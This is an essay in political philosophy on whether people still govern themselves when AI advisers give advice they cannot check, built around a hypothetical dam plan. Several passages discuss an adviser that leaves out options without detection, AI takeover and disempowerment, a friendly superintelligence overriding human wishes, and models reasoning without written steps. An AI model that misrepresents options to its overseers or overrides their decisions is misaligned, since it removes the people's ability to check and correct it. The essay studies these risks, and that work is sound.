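# Human self-government when advisers far outthink the people they advise

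## Deciding on advice that nobody can check

Self-government means that a people makes its own binding decisions, directly or through representatives, but it has always involved advice. Parliaments consult generals, engineers and central bankers, and the people who vote have nearly always known less about the matter than their advisers. A growing share of the advice now comes from AI systems. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI "increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies, and electoral systems". Philosophers and economists have long studied decisions in which one party relies on another that knows more. They mostly assumed that both parties were human, and it is not obvious how much of their work still applies when one can far outthink the other.

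Suppose a legislature has to accept or reject an AI system's plan to rebuild a dam, which would require 20,000 people to leave their homes. Over the years, the system has answered 300 engineering questions that people could check, and it got them all right. Nobody can check this plan, because neither the legislature's engineers nor anyone they have asked can follow the reasoning from the survey data to the design. The legislature still has to vote, and rejecting the plan would leave the old dam standing above the people who live below it.

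The legislature is the principal, meaning the person or body that has the right to decide and on whose behalf the adviser gives advice. The AI system is the adviser, meaning whoever recommends a decision without having the right to make it. Patients and surgeons have the same relationship, as do clients and lawyers. The plan is uncheckable advice, meaning advice that the principal cannot show to be correct, by its own reasoning or a trusted test, before it must act. A principal's own reasoning includes that of the staff and outside reviewers it can call on, so a plan is not uncheckable merely because few politicians are engineers. If a large team could work through the plan in ten years but the vote is in March, the plan is still uncheckable when the legislature votes.

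Given the adviser's record, the plan may very well be right even though nobody can check it. The decision would be much easier if the adviser kept making mistakes, because people would then have little reason to follow its advice. The same difficulty arises if the adviser is far ahead of people only on dams. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses "superintelligence" for something broader, general artificial intelligence that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and could transform the economy across a very wide range of sectors.

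### Missing facts and reasoning out of reach

An adviser and a principal have an information gap when the adviser knows facts that the principal lacks but could be given. For example, the system may have readings from boreholes in the valley floor that the legislature's engineers have never seen. If the engineers are given the readings, they can judge the foundations for themselves.

A gap of this kind opened in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had examined internal evidence from the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public material, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground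 that it could help other developers. Readers cannot check the conclusions because they lack facts that Anthropic could supply at any time. Supplying them might not settle the matter, since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but everyone would at least be uncertain about the same evidence.

A reasoning gap is worse, because the principal could not follow the adviser's reasoning even if it knew everything the adviser knows. Sometimes the only obstacle is length. The adviser may have compared millions of designs, and although each comparison is simple, people repeating them all would not finish until long after the vote. In other cases the adviser relies on a pattern for which engineers have no concept, and more time may not help them. The dam decision is defined to have a reasoning gap, so the legislature can have every measurement in the file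 and still be unable to see why this design follows from them.

Asking the adviser to explain itself may not reveal all of its reasoning. Current AI systems often write out intermediate steps that people can read, but they can also do some reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of an OpenAI model working with no written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The model was roughly estimated to solve half of the tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because the tests were nearly too easy to measure its limit. Planning a dam takes people far longer than that, but the result is enough to show that a page of reasons from such a system may leave out steps that mattered to the answer.

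Subpoenas, audits and disclosure laws can supply missing facts, but they do very little for a committee that has the facts and can't follow the reasoning. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the gap is in facts or in reasoning. A company that runs an adviser might well claim that the adviser's reasons are too difficult for anyone to follow when the company is in fact withholding facts. A sensible legislature would demand all the facts first, and accept that it faces a reasoning gap only if its engineers still can't follow the reasoning once they have them.

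### Four grades of checkability

Even a wide reasoning gap may do no harm if people can check the answer some other way. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, but how much easier varies a good deal, so it helps to sort advice into four grades.

1. The principal can check the answer itself. The adviser reports that a clause in a new water bill contradicts a law passed forty years ago. Finding the conflict meant searching the entire statute book. Confirming it takes one clerk with both texts open.
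2. A trusted test can check the answer without anyone understanding it. The adviser proposes a recipe for concrete, and nobody can say why it should be strong. Engineers cast some cylinders, let them cure and crush them in a press. (A mathematical proof that a computer program has verified line by line is in the same position.)
3. The only evidence is the adviser's record. Each spring the adviser forecasts the grain harvest from patterns nobody can trace, and the ministry has to order imports before the harvest comes in. The forecasts have been good for twenty years.
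4. An error comes to light only when it is too late. The adviser designs a store for nuclear waste that must stay sealed for ten thousand years. If the seal gives way after nine hundred, nobody who approved the design will hear about it.

The advice on the conflict of laws and the concrete can be checked. Neither the harvest forecast nor the advice on the waste store can be checked when the decision is made, but the forecast can be checked later. If it is wrong, the ministry loses a year's grain, everyone sees it, and people trust the adviser less the next spring. No such record can build up for the waste store, because nobody is around to see the outcomes. The grades classify questions rather than advisers, so one adviser could give advice of all four grades in a single morning.

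The dam decision at first looks like the harvest forecast, with an even better record behind it. But an adviser that errs on one question in a hundred would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The clean record therefore makes an error rate much above 1% unlikely, but leaves open whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. Most legislatures would be very happy with a human adviser who erred so rarely.

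However, the arithmetic holds only if the dam plan is the same sort of question as the 300. People were able to check the 300 but cannot check this one, quite possibly because it is harder. The 300 were also all engineering questions, while the dam plan involves moving 20,000 people, which is more than engineering. Part of the plan is also like the waste store. If the spillway, the channel that carries flood water safely past the dam, is too small for a flood that comes once in five hundred years, people downstream will not find out until that flood comes.

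### Why trusting an engineer is different

Legislatures already act on advice they cannot check. They approve dams even though hardly any of their members could check a human engineer's stress calculations. This is a good reason not to treat every reliance on an AI system as a constitutional crisis. But a legislature that trusts a human engineer relies on much more than the engineer.

For one thing, other people trained in the same methods can check the engineer's calculations, and some of them would be glad to find a mistake. A politician who takes the engineer's word is relying on a chain of people that ends with people who understand the design. In the dam decision, nobody in the chain understands the plan. The legislature could ask a second AI system to review it, which might help a lot. But legislators wouldn't be able to follow the reviewer's reasoning either, and two systems trained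 on similar data may well make the same mistake.

An engineer also has the ordinary human limits, which everyone knows roughly from experience. People get tired, get attached to their first idea, and slant reports to please whoever is paying. Second signatures and conflict-of-interest rules exist because of failings like these. AI systems can fail where nobody would think to look. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents that OpenAI's own researchers use succeed at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). A manager used to human engineers would probably not have predicted the second result from the first. OpenAI calls this unevenness "the jagged frontier" in the subtitle of *Research acceleration*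 (2026).

An AI adviser's speed can also make its advice harder to check by asking questions. A committee can ask an engineer why the spillway is where it is, notice a hesitation and ask again, and in an afternoon it can cover a decent part of what the engineer thought about. An AI adviser will answer questions too, but an afternoon of answers may cover only a small part of the work behind its plan, and the committee has to choose its questions without knowing where the plan is weak. With some systems, questioning will not get the committee far at all. Pournaras and colleagues note that black-box algorithms, whose inner workings people cannot read, cannot easily explain their actions, and they list this among the technical limits of AI in government.

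### AI systems at the end of 2026

The dam adviser is invented, but real AI systems already beat people on many tests, though they remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that AI has surpassed humans on a growing list of benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). A common yardstick is METR's "time horizon", the time people need for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research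 are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations but its staff considered none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

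This pattern should worry anyone inclined to approve the dam plan on the strength of the 300 questions. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress, rewards a system for correct answers, so it works best where a computer can mark the answer automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that performance may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks, too, often cover only work that is easy to grade. On their own messier tasks, the leading models averaged 65%.

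Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do in real work. Naam estimates that the task length AI systems should manage with 80% success, judging by benchmarks, is 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own research work. The multiplier is shaky because it relies on converting scores on one index into METR's hours, but only a very large error in that conversion would eliminate the gap. An AI adviser is likely to be at its best on questions people can check, so a clean record on those questions may overstate how reliable its other advice is.

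AI is improving in the areas where it has been weak. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If this continues and AI advisers become as good at siting dams and resettling towns as they are at writing code, their advice would be right more often. But it would be no easier to check, and probably harder, because the plans would be more ambitious and the people reading them would be no more capable than before.

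AI companies already divide work this way. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes systems that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. Unlike the legislature, which cannot try out the dam, these people can often run an experiment to see if a result holds up.

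In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI systems outright, but nobody has proposed that for the dam. The members will debate and vote, and the result will bind everyone in the valley. Yet if they vote yes only because they had no basis for voting any other way, it is hard to say what they contributed. If they vote no because they don't understand the plan, they may be rejecting the one that would have kept people safe. What would make the vote, whichever way it goes, the people's own decision?

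## What it means for a people to govern itself

If the legislature votes for the dam, the decision is legally the people's own, because their representatives made it by the rules. Most philosophers who write about self-government want more than that. Some hold that a people governs itself when its laws express what its members jointly intend (authorship). Others say it does so when the outcome would have been different had the people decided otherwise (control). Republican philosophers care most that nobody could impose an outcome on the people at will (freedom from domination). In a healthy democracy with ordinary human advisers, these three conditions are usually met together, so it rarely matters which one a person means, but it matters a good deal once everyone follows the same adviser.

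### Joint authorship

The authorship view starts from individual lives. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, describes the ideal of being part-author of one's life story, "rather than merely the passive protagonist in it". Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, extend this ideal to politics. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in a country's social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If the country replaced its legislature with the algorithm, its laws would improve and nobody would rank above anybody else, since all citizens would equally lack power over the laws. Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens would still lose something important, and they use five premises to argue for what it is.

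1. It is good for people to be the authors of their own lives. Someone who chooses a spouse has something that a person who gets the same spouse in a lottery lacks, even if both marriages turn out well.
2. People are the authors of whatever expresses their intentions. Liking the result is not enough. Their intentions have to bring it about, and in the normal way rather than by a fluke.
3. Intentions can be joint. A group jointly intends something if each member aims at the group's doing it, each has a plan to contribute that fits with the others' plans, and most will do their part if they think enough others will.
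4. Whatever expresses a joint intention has joint authors, and joint authorship is valuable in much the same way as individual authorship. The members of a jazz quartet are joint authors of a song that none of them controls.
5. In a democracy, the citizens' joint intentions can shape what the state does.

If all this is right, democracy can make citizens the joint authors of their political affairs, and that is part of its value. Lovett and Zuehl illustrate this with the creation of Social Security in the United States. Suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, and voted for Franklin Roosevelt because they thought enough others would too. If their votes led to the law of 1935, those voters were among its authors.

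The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Lovett and Zuehl support mainly with examples (a marriage, a business partnership, a marching band). Anyone who thinks a single band member has no real share in authoring the march will not be persuaded. The fifth premise is partly factual. Many people vote out of habit or dislike of the other side, and it is not clear how many of them share an intention about any particular law.

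### One vote among millions

The obvious objection is that nothing in politics is up to the individual voter. A woman can prevent a marriage by turning down her suitor, but her vote against a dam will very probably make no difference to whether it is built. Lovett and Zuehl divide this objection into several and answer each separately.

One complaint is about causation. A single vote almost never changes the result, so it may seem to cause nothing. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory even if the winner didn't need it. (If ten people push a car that nine could have moved, all ten moved it.)

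Partly causing something is not the same as controlling it, and people do seem to need control over their private lives to be authors of those lives. Lovett and Zuehl agree that no citizen controls the state, but deny that joint authors need individual control. For example, if two housemates agree on blue and paint the house together, both are authors of its colour.

Lovett and Zuehl reject the assumption that people's authorship is proportional to their own causal influence, which underlies the worry that one share in 300 million is too small to be worth anything. What matters on their account is how much the joint intention achieved, and an intention can achieve a lot precisely because millions of people share it. They keep only a minimum condition, that nobody is an author of a policy on which they had no influence.

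If sharing authorship doesn't dilute it, as this reply claims, why not let the whole country vote on whom each person marries? Lovett and Zuehl answer that most people would often lose the vote, and that even the winners' authorship would be fragile, since they would have lost it if they had wanted to marry someone else. This is a good answer about marriage, but citizens also lose votes on policy. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people on the losing side have less self-government, though they may still share authorship of the general character of policy. For example, Britons who disagree about the National Health Service's budget can all share authorship of the service's existence. By the same reasoning, residents of the valley who voted against the dam's supporters do not share authorship of the decision to build it. At most they share authorship of a system that settles such things by majority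 vote, which may be little consolation for having to move.

### Control and domination

Control is easier to test for than authorship, because nobody has to work out what the voters intended. The test is whether the outcome would have changed if the people had decided the other way. Lovett and Zuehl still make some use of this idea. In one of their examples, a country elects a right-wing party, but if the Communists had won, a foreign power would have launched a coup and installed the right-wing party anyway. The voters got what they wanted and their votes brought it about, but Lovett and Zuehl regard the voters' authorship as impaired because they could not have put anyone else in power.

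A group can lack an alternative even when each member is free to want one. The labourers who built the pyramids could not collectively decide to go back to their farms, because overseers would have executed anyone who started organizing. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that the labourers had no other option as a group, and so were not joint authors of the pyramids.

Republicans look at what others could do to the people, even if they never do it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to Rome, where a slave whose kind master let him do much as he pleased was still a slave. On this account, someone dominates a person's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time still dominates them, because they speak by the employer's permission. Interference includes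 removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. It matters for what follows that misrepresentation counts as interference.

Every state interferes with its citizens, and this one may be about to move 20,000 of them. Pettit does not count such interference as domination if citizens share adequate control over the state on sufficiently equal terms, through elections, courts and public protest. He offers a "tough-luck test" for whether they do. People who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think that it went against them by bad luck, and that a properly working system would have produced it even without any hostility from officials.

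The tests give different verdicts on some simple cases.

| Case | Are citizens authors of the laws? | Would deciding otherwise change the outcome? | Could anyone impose an outcome at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind dictator, whom nobody can remove, passes laws that everyone likes | No | No | Yes, the dictator |
| An algorithm that nobody can overrule writes perfect laws | No | No | No, if an algorithm has no will |
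| Elders make the laws, and the community can easily remove them | Only of the elders' rule | Yes, by removing the elders | No, while removal stays easy |

The dictator's subjects do have laws that suit them. Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy: sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say over one's own business, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits one's deepest values. A surgeon who overrides a patient's refusal and performs the operation that best fits everything the patient cares about takes away her sovereignty without alienating her from the life she goes on to lead. A man who freely picks a career he despises has sovereignty but is alienated. The dictator's subjects may have non-alienation, but they have no sovereignty. Joint authorship requires more than either, because the laws have to fit what the citizens want and also exist because the citizens wanted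 them.

### An adviser that never gives orders

Suppose the legislature has adopted all of its adviser's recommendations for twenty years, on schools and taxes as well as dams. No law requires it to. The adviser cannot build anything, evict anyone or punish a member who votes against its advice.

On the control test, the legislature seems to be governing, since the members can stop the dam by voting no. But that power may matter little if the legislature closed its engineering department ten years ago and nobody has another design. The members can then choose only between a plan they don't understand and an old dam that may give way. Lovett and Zuehl hold that people have more authorship over a choice when they have more options they see as decent and importantly different. Someone who must become an engineer or be shot has little authorship over their engineering career. The legislature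 isn't quite in that position, but it is closer to it than its formal right to vote no would suggest.

As for authorship, the adviser is most like the elders. The citizens are authors of the practice of following its advice, provided they could easily stop, and perhaps of a broad aim such as making the valley safe. They are not authors of the choice of site or of which villages have to go. They don't become authors of those choices because they would have approved the plan if they had understood it. Lovett and Zuehl reject the same defence of legislatures whose members are chosen by lottery, study the issues and pass what everyone else would supposedly have passed with the same information. Authorship depends on what people actually intend, not on what they would have intended in better circumstances. Lovett and Zuehl also doubt that people express their intentions when a third party constantly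 arranges the world to fulfil them, as a very good adviser does.

The adviser might do best on non-alienation. If it knows what people care about, its laws may fit their values better than any the legislature would have written alone. Someone who cares only about non-alienation will see little wrong with the legislature agreeing with the adviser for twenty years.

Nobody can check the adviser's plan, so the adviser could leave out a design that spares the villages without the members of the legislature noticing. Pettit counts misrepresenting the options in this way as interference, and the power to do it at will as domination. On his account, the adviser dominates the legislature even if every plan so far has been honest, provided that the adviser has a will.

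### When a company or a ministry controls the adviser

If a company can adjust what the adviser recommends, it doesn't matter whether the software has a will, because the company's managers have one. They know they could move the reservoir to benefit a construction firm they own, and that nobody in the legislature could tell. On Pettit's account, they dominate the legislature from the day they have this power.

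Nothing has changed on the control test, since the members can still vote no. Such a large change seems as if it should affect self-government, and this is the best reason to think self-government involves more than control. Authorship suffers if the company uses its power, because Lovett and Zuehl require authentic intentions, which people are unlikely to have if someone has manipulated them into their convictions. If the company leaves the adviser alone, the citizens have as much authorship as before, and only the republican test detects the company's unused power.

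*Digital Domination* (2025) claims more broadly that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. That seems too strong for someone who can check an answer or switch to a rival system in a minute, but it is much more plausible for a legislature with one adviser and no engineers.

Control by a ministry may be worse, because the legislature is supposed to check the ministry. Pettit thinks that rules against discrimination by the state may be effective only if the constitution divides power among bodies that check one another. A ministry that controls the adviser also controls what the legislature believes its options are. It could flood a district because it voted against the government and claim that the choice was based on geology. Even if the ministry did not do this, residents of a flooded district would have little reason to believe they had merely been unlucky.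 On Pettit's view, good intentions at the ministry do not solve this problem, and the remedy has to be legal. The law might, for example, let someone outside the ministry inspect and change the adviser's instructions.

### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living alongside a superintelligent AI would be unfree even if no company or ministry controlled it and it wished them well. The paper responds to researchers who hope to make superintelligent AI safe by making it friendly. It opens with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. A pet given the run of the house still has an owner who could restrict it. Similarly, a superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices however kindly it felt, and freedom requires that nobody have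 that capacity.

Sparrow considers whether the system could act only as an executive, carrying out what people want after listening to their deliberations. He sees some merit in this idea. But he argues that a government is compatible with freedom only if citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might instead try to guarantee that it never wants to harm anyone. It could still do harm if it wanted to, so Sparrow thinks they would have to make it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that they could, and points out that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of people's interests would be dangerous if the idea were wrong. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

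One objection is that advice is not power. Sparrow has in mind a system that could do as it liked with people, whereas the dam adviser only writes documents, which the legislature may reject. This is a good reason not to call every clever adviser a master, but it becomes weaker as people lose the ability to check the advice or get it elsewhere, because an adviser who is their only source of evidence about the options can strongly influence what they choose. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that influencing people's beliefs and preferences to suit one's own interests is a way of exercising power, and that AI systems might indirectly influence civilization in this way.

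Others will object that domination needs an agent with a will, and that a computer program has none. Pettit defines an agent broadly, as any system that can reliably bring about a goal across varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Consciousness isn't required, so an AI system that revises its plan for the dam in response to new survey data might well qualify. But Pettit also holds that agents can dominate others only if they know about their power, and it is far from settled what would count as an AI system knowing this.

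Sparrow's argument does not apply to an adviser that has no will. But the citizens who installed the algorithm that writes perfect laws have clearly stopped governing themselves, even though it has no will and Lovett and Zuehl think it plausible that a mere algorithm cannot coerce anyone. People who are sceptical about machine minds can therefore dismiss the talk of masters and pets, but they still face the problem of authorship.

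Sparrow's argument also concerns a power that the dam adviser may not have yet. For Pettit, people are dominated only by a power that someone already has. The possibility that someone might gain such a power is a risk, and people should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is. If the legislature can still get a second opinion and reject the adviser's advice, the adviser doesn't dominate it now, though the chance that it will one day lose that ability is a reason for precautions.

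Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and asks whether that would be so bad. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would also dominate them, so anyone convinced by Sparrow should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck also imagines that people, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten them. An AI system able to act against their wishes stops them, which seems better than a future in which it could not. Luck infers that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still step in for the right reasons, as parents do with children.

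Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent for this. Even if it were, his argument would only give a reason to accept less freedom. The people in the story are not governing themselves when the AI system stops them, although it is very good that it does.

### Intentions that the adviser has shaped

So far the people's intentions have been their own, and the doubt has been whether the law expresses them. Suppose instead that the members and the public spend months questioning the adviser and come to want exactly this dam. When the law passes, it expresses a joint intention that nearly everybody shares. Are the people the law's authors if the adviser gave them that intention?

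Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, asks this question about voters who get their opinions from politicians, as voters often do. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted to let Americans invest Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Before the debates, about 70% of the public liked the idea. Afterwards, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position adopted it, and Bush supporters who had opposed the idea became much more likely to favour it. Lovett also describes a study in which state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. Simply stating their position changed people's minds, and adding more arguments made no further difference.

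Lovett thinks autonomous choice has two conditions, both matters of degree. People must know the relevant consequences of their choices, and they must be free of certain kinds of influence by others.

A good adviser could help with the knowledge condition. Lovett reports that most Americans in 1954 could not name a single branch of the federal government, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Members who learn from a reliable source that the old dam is about to fail are better placed to choose than members who don't know. But to count as knowledge, a belief has to be well founded as well as true. Someone who goes into banking on an astrologer's word doesn't know that banking will suit them, even if it does. The adviser's 300 correct answers are far better evidence than a horoscope, but they were answers to questions people could check, so it remains doubtful whether the members know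 that the dam is safe or only believe it.

The condition of independence is harder to meet. Lovett imagines a master rhetorician who can convince you of anything, and who uses only good reasons to convince you to eat your greens. You end up with a true belief for the right reasons, but Lovett still finds this unsettling because you are "putty in the hands" of someone who could just as easily have convinced you of something else. Lovett proposes that influence tends to impair autonomy if it could easily have failed to leave people with a correct view based on reasons. An adviser that far outthinks the legislature may be in the rhetorician's position, because even if its arguments are excellent, the members might have found bad ones equally convincing.

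This argument may prove too much, since a patient whose brilliant and honest doctor talks her into an operation would also seem to lose some autonomy. Lovett is tentative about the rhetorician, and only "inclined to think" that trusting party leaders as a shortcut raises the same problem. But how easily persuasion could have gone wrong depends on more than the persuader's talent. If the doctor lied, other doctors might notice. Of two equally persuasive advisers, one that others could catch misleading the legislature is less like the rhetorician than one that nobody could catch. On this reading, people can author intentions that an adviser helped to form, so long as something besides the adviser's good will keeps it honest. Republicans want the same safeguard for their own reasons, so the two views are closer here than they appear.

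Lovett argues that when a country lets its central bank set interest rates, the rates express the bank's will and not the public's. On this view, that is normally a reason against handing over such decisions. But the reason is weaker if citizens are already too ignorant and malleable to author policy, because they have less authorship to lose. Lovett thinks equality may still count against giving experts more power. Even so, anyone who doubts that the vote on the dam was ever the people's own may wonder why the better judge should not decide.

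## The argument that the better judge should decide

Someone who wants the adviser to settle the question of the dam could argue as follows.

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others. A dam that holds is better than one that bursts, and some ways of choosing which villages must go are fairer than others.
2. Some judge finds the better answers more reliably than anyone else.
3. People can tell who this judge is.
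4. Whoever knows better should decide.

If all four premises are true, the adviser should decide about the dam, and probably about a great deal else.

The argument goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, which compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned to navigate. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving better-educated citizens more than one vote. Philosophers now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", and it still has defenders. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argued in a book that uninformed and irrational voters should abstain, and in an article that the law should not let them vote.

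Opponents of this argument have usually been able to deny that a better judge exists. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Rost (2026) discusses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thought that no group of people could in practice have the knowledge and virtue such rulers would need, and that no group had ever shown them. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI system might have the knowledge. Opponents would then have to explain why a judge who knows better still shouldn't rule.

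### What makes the better judge boss?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are. He denies that knowing better puts someone in charge, and calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". Someone can be right about what to do and still have no answer to "what makes you boss?"

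Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, gives the example of a dietitian who knows better than her brother-in-law what he should eat but still may not force him to eat it. He could give her authority over his meals by consenting to it, but Estlund points out that most people have never consented to their government's authority. Rulers need another basis for their authority, and expertise has long been a tempting one.

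Estlund does allow expertise to be a basis for authority, but he holds that nobody has authority over others, or may legitimately coerce them, without a justification that is acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" excludes crazy and vicious views but includes a wide range of views that conflict with one another. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this test to the idea of giving graduates or economists more political power. A citizen might suspect that graduates have biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. Estlund took no position on whether such doubts are correct, but he argued that if a reasonable person could have them, nobody can justify the arrangement to that person by pointing to the graduates' superior judgment.

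Caplan answered, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reply than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement seems close to a circular defence of democracy. The comparison is a fair reply to people who think numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund isn't one of them. His argument is circular if only people who already want equal votes count as qualified. He can avoid this by counting anyone sane and decent, but some of those people may reject democracy, and he would have to justify it to them too.

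Brennan's reply is harder to answer. His "anti-authority tenet" holds that ignorant and irrational people shouldn't be boss, without claiming that knowledgeable people should be. The valley's 20,000 residents could ask Estlund's question of the legislators, who are about to move them because of a plan the legislators don't understand: what makes *them* boss? Anyone who relies on Estlund to defend the vote on the dam has to answer that. But Brennan's tenet is only a reason to take power away from some people, and doesn't establish who should get it. It also needs a fixed standard of competence. If voters only have to be reasonably well informed, the arrival of a brilliant adviser doesn't disqualify any of them, but if they have to match the best judge available, it disqualifies them all, including the well-informed voters Brennan wanted to put in charge.

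### When nobody doubts who is wiser

Estlund recommends taking seriously the possibility that there is no answer to epistocracy, if only to find a better one. His own answer relies partly on reasonable people disagreeing about who the experts are. But an AI system might have such a long and varied record that no reasonable person would doubt its superior judgment. That judgment alone would still not give it the right to rule. However, Estlund told Caplan that expertise can justify authority if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, and the system's claim might meet that standard.

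Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, take a similar view of who should choose the values that AI systems follow. If people were certain which rules were right, they could justify imposing those rules by showing that they were right. Because people are uncertain, that justification is incomplete, and giving everyone affected a say is supposed to complete it. On this account, there would be much less need for democracy if a judge removed all the uncertainty.

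Steingrüber and Baum note that people are uncertain whether there are objective answers about what anyone ought to do, whether only one set of answers is correct, and whether anybody has a reliable way to find them. The adviser's three hundred correct answers about engineering have no bearing on these questions. Everyone in the valley could agree that the adviser has no equal on spillways and still disagree about whether it chose the right villages to flood. To meet Estlund's requirement, they would also have to agree about its judgment of justice, and there is no sign of such agreement about any judge.

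Many liberal philosophers hold that rulers must justify their power by "public reason", meaning reasons that all citizens can follow and assess. Rost argues that if there is a reasoning gap, citizens can't assess the justification even when they can see all of it, and thinks political philosophy would need new theory to say what legitimate rule could then be. Someone might reply that citizens don't have to follow the reasoning, because "it has always been right" is a reason anyone can follow. That is a good reply as long as citizens can judge for themselves whether the system has been right.

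*Authority and Expertise* tries to argue against rule by experts without relying on doubts about who they are. It holds that an expert's authority could be justified only as a correction for other people's unreliability, and only if those who adopt a policy of obeying don't then run into very similar problems. A legislature that can't tell a good dam from a bad one may be no better at telling whether it should still obey the adviser after the company has updated it. The objection has less force where obeying is easy, as when the instruction is to open a gate, which takes no knowledge of engineering.

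A wiser ruler might also have worse options. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reply does not block every form of epistocracy, but makes the modest point that the feasible options may depend on who is choosing. For example, residents who helped decide on the dam might agree to move together and plan the new town. If the adviser decreed the same dam, the police might have to carry them out of their houses. Voters who chose the second-best dam might therefore end up with a better result than an adviser who chose the best one. A very wise adviser would presumably foresee this, and might well recommend that people decide.

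### An artificial sovereign

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, describes a judge who would make most defences of democracy harder to sustain. The idea of such a ruler has more public support than one might expect. In a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% in China and was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

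Lechterman first considers milder proposals, such as giving each citizen a personal bot that negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. These systems are meant to carry out what people want. The "algocrat" would instead govern by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would draw on everything people have digitized, including scholarship on the biases in that material. It would have information about citizens' preferences, but it would decide when they mattered and how to settle conflicts between them.

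Some people defend democracy because it tends to protect rights, avoid violence and make people richer. Lechterman thinks they have no principled objection to an algocrat that did all this better. They can object that present systems are biased and open to hacking, but if engineers fixed these problems, handing over power would become a moral obligation. Rost describes one possible reply, which is that judging a ruler by results requires an independent standard of good results, and a system that far outthinks people may be the only one able to tell whether the official measures still track what people care about. This is a good reason to distrust reports of the algocrat's success, but it isn't an objection to an algocrat that really does govern better. Another possible defence comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups of people who think differently can outperform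 individual experts. Rost notes that she has in mind people whose minds work in broadly the same way, and that nobody has shown the result would hold against a very different kind of mind, such as an AI system.

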